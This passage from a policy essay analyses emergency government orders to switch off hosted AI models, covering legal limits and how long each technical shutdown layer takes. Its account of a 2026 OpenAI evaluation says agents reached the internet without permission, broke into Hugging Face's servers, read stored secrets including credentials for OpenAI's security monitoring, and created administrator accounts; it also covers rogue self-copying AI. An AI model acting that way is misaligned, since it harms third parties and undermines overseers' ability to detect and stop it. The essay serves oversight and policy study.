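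By the same reasoning, the government could defend an order against an AI agent that breaks into computers, because the order would target conduct. It would have more difficulty defending an order against a chatbot that explains how to make a dangerous virus, because the danger there is in the text itself. Congress also gave TikTok's owner about nine months to comply, and the courts heard both sides before the deadline, whereas an emergency order would allow neither that much time nor a prior hearing.

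In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films before cinemas showed them. The Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and go to court promptly, and that any restraint before the court's decision must be brief. If those rules applied to chatbots, the Kill Switch Act would be vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it leaves it to the company to sue and sets no deadline for a ruling. Congress could meet this objection fairly well by requiring the government to go to court within a day or two. This would reduce safety little, because the model would stay off in the meantime.

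### Due process

The law has long allowed officials to act before holding a hearing when the danger is urgent, so the objection is strongest against what happens after the order. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company's first appeal goes to the official who issued the order, and that official can reject it by doing nothing for five days. The Secretary must report the determination to Congress but need not give the company any reasons, and a company that does not know the evidence cannot rebut it or fix the fault.

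The government might reply that the company can go straight to the appeals court, and that some evidence has to stay secret. In the China Telecom Americas case, the FCC handled secrecy by relying on an unclassified record that was enough on its own to support the decision. An AI shutdown order could also rest on an unclassified record, with a short written summary on the first day and a fuller one within a week.

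The bill lets only the addressee of an order petition or ask for review, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the loss of Fable 5, would have no clear route to court under it. Letting every user sue could overload the courts. A reasonable compromise would be to hear only customers, such as hospitals, that can show serious harm, and to let the judge exempt them from part of the order.

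### State and federal orders

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws on a subject. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would have pre-empted them and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Anthropic's draft would pre-empt some state AI laws. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would all leave stronger state laws in place.

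The case for federal pre-emption is stronger for shutdown orders than for most AI rules. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and a California order to stop inference would cut off users in Texas and France, who cannot vote in California. State and federal officials could also give a company contradictory orders during an emergency. If the military were using the model, the federal government would almost certainly challenge the state's order in court.

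States reply that they cannot rely on Washington to act. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate not to give up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". A state could avoid much of the conflict by limiting its order to users within its borders, but, like Italy's order on ChatGPT, this would not protect anyone from harm caused by users elsewhere.

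Congress could instead let a state order take effect nationwide for a day or two, after which it would lapse unless a federal judge extended it. This would allow a state to act when federal officials did not, without letting one governor decide for the whole country.

### Political abuse

A president could use a shutdown power to punish a company for its politics, or threaten to. This fear is reasonable, because a judge found that the FCC's treatment of ABC was probably retaliation for protected speech. In November 2026, staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If those staff assess how dangerous a model is, a company that has quarrelled with the president will doubt their assessment.

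Requiring a judge's approval first, as Anthropic's draft does, gives the best protection against this. Judges can act within a day, as in the Coreflood case, although they may defer heavily to officials who cite national security. Evidence from independent evaluators would make that deference less dangerous, but evaluators paid by developers may be too lenient. Publishing the reasons for an order would also help. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline, and it exempts non-public information submitted by companies from freedom of information laws.

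Supporters of a statute can point out that the government has already shut down two models without one. Clear conditions would give a company a standard to hold officials to. But the Kill Switch Act does not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls in the same way again, so an official who could not meet the Act's conditions might send another letter instead. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the Act's procedure the only lawful way to order a hosted model offline.

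Officials can also abuse the power by not using it, for instance to spare a company that has supported the president. Courts rarely force an agency to act in an emergency, so a power held by one federal official offers little protection against favouritism. This is another argument for letting a state issue its own short-term order.

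## How a running AI model is switched off, and how long it takes

A frontier AI model runs in many places at once. Customers use it through the developer's website and through cloud companies, and the developer's staff use it in their own research. Agents built on it, which carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser, may be running on other people's computers. Anyone ordered to halt the model has to deal with all of these uses, including some that other people control.

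| Layer | Who can act | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| New requests | the developer | send a request and see it fail |
| Keys and logins | the developer | try a revoked key |
| Requests in progress | the developer | only through the developer's logs |
| Inference servers | the developer or the data centre's owner | inspect the servers and the software that assigns them work |
| Copies sold through cloud partners | each cloud company | send a request through each cloud |
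| The developer's internal use | the developer | inspect its internal systems |
| Agents on other people's systems | the owners of those systems | ask the owners for their network records |
| Weights | whoever holds a copy | read the access logs, which cannot rule out an unknown copy |
| Chips, network and power | data centre owners, network operators, power companies | visit, or read the electricity meter |

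### Closing the service to customers

A customer's request first arrives at a gateway, a set of machines that check the customer's key and pass the request to a server running the model. The quickest way to halt one model is to make the gateway refuse every request that names it. Engineers change a setting and copy it to the gateway machines around the world. It is fair to assume this takes one to ten minutes at a company that changes such settings every day. Anthropic completed the whole June 2026 shutdown in less than five hours, which gives an upper limit.

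The developer's other models keep working, and careful customers write their software to switch to one of them automatically. Software without this fallback fails immediately.

A customer's key is a long password that its software sends with each request. Revoking keys is useful against particular customers, such as a criminal group, but it is a poor way to halt a single model because the same key usually works for the developer's other models. Revocation may also be delayed, because servers often store the result of a key or login check for a while, so a revoked key or login can keep working until the next check. The delay could be anywhere from seconds to an hour, depending on the design (again an assumption).

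Requests already in progress keep running after the service stops accepting new ones. Their number equals the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by the average time each one takes. A service that receives 2,000 requests a second and takes 30 seconds to complete each one has 60,000 in progress at any moment. If the developer lets them finish, nearly all will be done within a few minutes. Ending them by force takes seconds, but some customers' programs will stop halfway through a task.

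Some developers also sell batch processing, in which a customer submits thousands of requests together and collects the answers within a day. Staff have to cancel the queued requests separately, or the servers may keep processing them for hours after the website has closed.

### Inference servers and cloud partners

Once the gateway refuses requests, the servers are idle, but they still hold the model in memory and would respond to anyone who reached them another way. A program called an orchestrator keeps a set number of copies of the model running and replaces any that fail, so an engineer has to set that number to zero before turning the servers off. Otherwise, the orchestrator may start new copies on other machines. For a large service, it is reasonable to assume that stopping the servers takes ten minutes to an hour, and any other model that shares them may go down too.

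This step is easy to reverse because the weights stay on disk. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the day after the June controls ended.

Cloud partners add a delay because the developer has to ask them to cut off access. In June, Amazon's cloud division announced that it was revoking access, 36 minutes after Anthropic announced the suspension. Netlify, a reseller, did not report failing requests until the next morning. A reasonable estimate for a willing partner is therefore half an hour to several hours, though status notices show only roughly when the machines stopped. A partner could take days if it wanted its lawyers to study the order first or insisted on receiving a separate order.

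### Internal use: OpenAI in July 2026

The hardest copies to find may be the ones run by the developer's own researchers. They start jobs themselves, often on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. These jobs may not pass through the gateway that customers use.

In July 2026, OpenAI had to find and stop its own agents after they broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. No government had ordered it to do so. The times below are in UTC. They come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except the time of the agents' last action at Hugging Face, which comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

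| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff take a compromised internal service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
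| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action at Hugging Face, after its security team cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs and finds evidence that its agents were the intruders |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
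| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all jobs using the main model's family; OpenAI locks down the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the model, including models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint that it had missed |

The agents had been on the internet for eleven and a half days by the time of the 19 July alert. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and took another ten days to stop the last checkpoint.

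Most of the lost time went to detecting the problem and deciding how to respond. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents using the internet when they were not allowed to a month before the June alert. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

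During the five and a half hours on 19 July, agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A model with that kind of access might be able to interfere with an attempt to stop it, so staff should shut it down from accounts that the model's jobs can't reach.

The missed checkpoint matters most for verification. If a government had asked on 23 July whether the model was off, OpenAI could have said yes in good faith and been wrong. Nobody noticed the checkpoint, probably because it was lightly used. An inspector could look for checkpoints left running by comparing the list of jobs staff know about with records of what every chip is doing, but would need deep access to the company's systems.

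Stopping internal use also interrupts other work. On 20 July, OpenAI at first cut outside network access for every job in the affected research environment, whichever model the job used. Axios reported that in late August the company was still pausing some model work and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

OpenAI has since changed its rule for alerts. Its monitors read the models' written reasoning and actions, and should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the alert is severe and on-call staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff would now need a good reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made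 that estimate knowing what to look for. The company was also building a tool to halt all evaluations of a given type at once, which suggests that in July it had no quick way to do this.

### Agents on other people's systems

An agent built on a hosted model works in a loop. The model reads the situation and chooses an action, then a program carries out the action and sends the result back to the model. When the developer stops answering requests to the model, the agent stops at its next request, usually within seconds or minutes. But anything it has already set up, such as a scheduled program or a rented server, keeps running. Accounts it created stay open, and another agent could use them.

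The developer can clean up its own systems. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On someone else's system, normally only the owner can do this. Hugging Face cut off the agents 46 hours after they first ran commands on its servers, and six days before OpenAI knew anything was wrong. It also had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace passwords and keys, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes. An owner who is watching will probably take hours to days to cut an agent off, but one who doesn't know the agent is there may take weeks or never act.

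During the first part of the Hugging Face case, a government could not have sent OpenAI an order. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it did not know which model the attacker had used, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI on 20 July, when credentials that OpenAI had found matched ones that Hugging Face knew were stolen. The research organisation RAND ran an exercise in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that working out who was behind the attack was a key need in that exercise too.

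A shutdown can also take a tool away from the people repairing the damage. Hugging Face used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. An order that switched off a widely used model during an attack could likewise leave many defenders without a model they rely on, so they would benefit from having a second one ready.

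### Securing the weights

Stopping every server halts a model only temporarily if somebody can copy the weights and start it elsewhere. A developer therefore also has to find all the stored copies, restrict who can open them and replace the encryption keys that protect them. OpenAI reported that the weights of its research model family were locked down four days after the alert. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys. The best available estimate for securing the weights is a few days, though a developer with fewer copies might do it in one day.

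Staff, including those who would study what went wrong, lose access to the model while it is locked up. Deleting the weights would protect better against theft, but it would destroy evidence and could not be undone if the order turned out to be a mistake.

An outsider can read the records of who opened or copied the model's files, but these are little help if a thief made a copy without leaving a trace. Developers also cannot recall copies they have published themselves, as with any open-weight model. Ted Lieu, co-author of the AI Kill Switch Act, said that the bill as written does not cover open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

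### Chips, network and power

If the developer cannot or will not act, officials can turn to whoever runs the building. Three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, studied how governments could halt dangerous AI through the hardware. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate how ready each measure is. "High" means that no technological hurdle stands in the way, and "low" means that there is not even a working prototype or that important details are undefined. The ratings most relevant to a shutdown are these:

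| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | high |
| Inspecting data centres periodically | high |
| Controls at the data centre, such as kill switches for chips | high |
| Deciding which data centres need monitoring | medium |
| Locating or restricting chips through features built into them | low |
| Making models that run only on particular hardware | low |
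| Monitoring or restricting personal computers | low |

The ratings suggest that a government could prepare now for a shutdown at known data centres, but that the technology to switch off chips remotely, wherever they are, isn't ready. A high rating doesn't mean that anyone has installed the measure. Model-specific hardware would be especially valuable against theft, because stolen weights would be useless without the right machines, but it is among the least developed ideas.

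Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a model that is confined to data centres, but they do not say how long it would take. A technician with access to the controls could probably disconnect a rack of servers in minutes, while officers arriving with a warrant would more likely need hours. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running when the grid fails, so if officials had the power company cut the supply, they would still need someone inside to switch off the backup power.

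Cutting the building's network connection is gentler on the equipment, but the chips can keep running the model. Both methods also affect every other customer in the building.

The three researchers acknowledge that the measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI and delay some of its benefits. They argue that it will be harder to halt AI later if governments do not start tracking hardware soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a later proposal from their institute by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances in capability worldwide but let people keep using current, safe AI. It is a plan for stopping research over years and would do little to help an official who has to halt one model within hours.

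### A model that has spread across the world

Barnett and colleagues write that if a model had copied itself onto personal computers in many countries, tracking down the copies could be effectively impossible, and that it is unclear whether anyone could shut them all down. They list some last resorts for further research, including switching off parts of the electrical grid.

The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI assumed to threaten the survival of the government or of humanity.

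The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that their electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with a pulse above 75 percent of its maximum strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Even then, the result would be very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities are probably well shielded too. The pulse might also destroy the power grid, which people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers could mistake the launches for an attack on them.

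The second is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to disable the root servers, the machines at the top of the domain name system. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the country. But most lookups would keep working for about a day, because other computers keep copies of the root servers' records, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead of names. Withdrawing routes, as Egypt did in 2011, would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably foreign. Physically disconnecting the internet is not feasible because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables existing or planned. Any of these methods would cause the damage of a national network shutdown on a global scale, and would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove each copy, without the internet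 to coordinate the work.

The third is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would spread to the same computers and use up their processing power, and others would search for copies and delete them. These programs do not exist yet, and people might lose control of them as well.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that planning and coordination before a crisis are essential, and that preventing such a crisis is paramount. The doubts about existing tools are convincing for the extreme case in the study, but they apply less to an ordinary stolen model on a few rented machines. The study also deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which Vermeer considers better than a nuclear pulse where officials can identify specific targets.

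### Knight Capital and the kill function

Financial firms had to think about how to stop software quickly long before AI developers did. On 1 August 2012, a fault at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, caused millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). When the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more of 80 stocks than it had sold, and had sold about $3.15 billion more of 74 others than it had bought, according to the regulator's order, quoted by Courthouse News. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

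Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff emails that could have revealed the problem, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody reviewed them in time. Once trading began, the firm kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the fault. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that Knight's risk-monitoring tool had no link to the system that sent the orders, so exceeding a limit did not stop them automatically. The company's shares lost three quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013).

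OpenAI's staff made a similar choice on 27 June 2026, when they left the evaluation running while they investigated an alert. A system that acts thousands of times a minute can do severe damage during a delay that would be harmless in most software, though operators naturally want to understand a fault before stopping a valuable system.

EU law requires trading firms to have a "kill functionality". Under Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. It must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, according to the text of the article in *Resilience of Trading Systems*. ESMA, the EU's markets authority, considers the function essential for managing risk (*Kill functionality*, 2017).

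The FCA's text of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to have their own kill function. They must be able to cancel a firm's orders if the firm is technically unable to do so, or after a regulator has suspended trading. The exchange therefore already has the duty and the means to act if the firm's own switch fails.

Both ideas would work for AI. A law could require a developer to know which model and which user or project is behind every running job, which would have helped OpenAI find its missing checkpoint. It could also require each cloud partner to be able to stop a model without the developer's help. But a developer may not know everywhere its agents have been, so stopping them can be harder than cancelling a share order, which takes a short message to a known exchange. Stopping a model also does not return stolen data, just as a kill function cannot reverse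 completed trades.

A legal duty is not enough. In 2010, two years before Knight's losses, the United States adopted a rule requiring brokers to control such risks. The US regulator, the SEC (2013), found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. The European regulation therefore also requires an annual self-assessment and stress tests. An AI developer could go further and work with its cloud partners to switch off a real model on a night when demand is low, to find out how long each partner takes.

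### An order served at noon

Suppose a government orders a developer to stop all use of a hosted model, including by its own staff. The developer runs the model on 8,000 chips for its own customers and 3,000 for internal work, mostly agents. Three cloud partners each run it on another 3,000 chips. A thief has copied the weights and runs them on 16 rented chips in a country that does not cooperate.

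These figures and the times in the table are assumptions. Three of the times are based on real cases. The first partner takes about as long as Amazon did in June, and searching for stray internal jobs and locking the weights take about as long as they did at OpenAI. The developer's records identify 98 percent of its internal jobs, measured by the number of chips they use. Staff find half of the remaining jobs each day.

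| Time | Event | Chips still running the model |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The order arrives | 20,016 |
| 12:30 | Staff have confirmed that it is genuine and decided what it requires; they notify the partners | 20,016 |
| 12:35 | The developer closes the service to its own customers and stops those servers | 12,016 |
| 13:10 | The first cloud partner stops | 9,016 |
| 14:00 | Staff stop the internal jobs they know about | 6,076 |
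| 14:30 | The second cloud partner stops | 3,076 |
| 17:30 | The third partner stops, after consulting its lawyers | 76 |
| Day 4 | Staff finish locking up the weights | about 20 |
| Day 6 | Staff find the last stray internal jobs | about 16 |
| No known date | The stolen copy stops | 0 |

The table omits programs that agents left on outside systems, because those programs don't need these chips. The developer can email the owners of those systems that afternoon, but some of the programs may keep running for weeks.

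By half past five the order has stopped 99.6 percent of the computing. The stolen copy could still serve a small group of hackers, since 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can easily hold a model the size of DeepSeek's R1.

The slowest partner prolongs the shutdown most. Excluding the stray jobs and the thief, the computing done after noon totals about 38,000 chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours each keeps running). The third partner, the slowest, accounts for 16,500 of these. If it were as quick as the first, the total would fall by 13,000. Cutting the developer's checking from half an hour to ten minutes would save about half as much. The developer should rehearse with its partners and agree with them in advance on what kind of order they will accept.

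If the third partner refused altogether, officials might have its building disconnected. If the building held 30,000 chips, this would switch off 27,000 doing other customers' work to stop the 3,000 running the model. A court order against the partner would therefore be a much better first step.

At 384 chip-hours a day, the thief's 16 chips will take a little over three months to do as much computing as the rest of the system did between the order's arrival and half past five.
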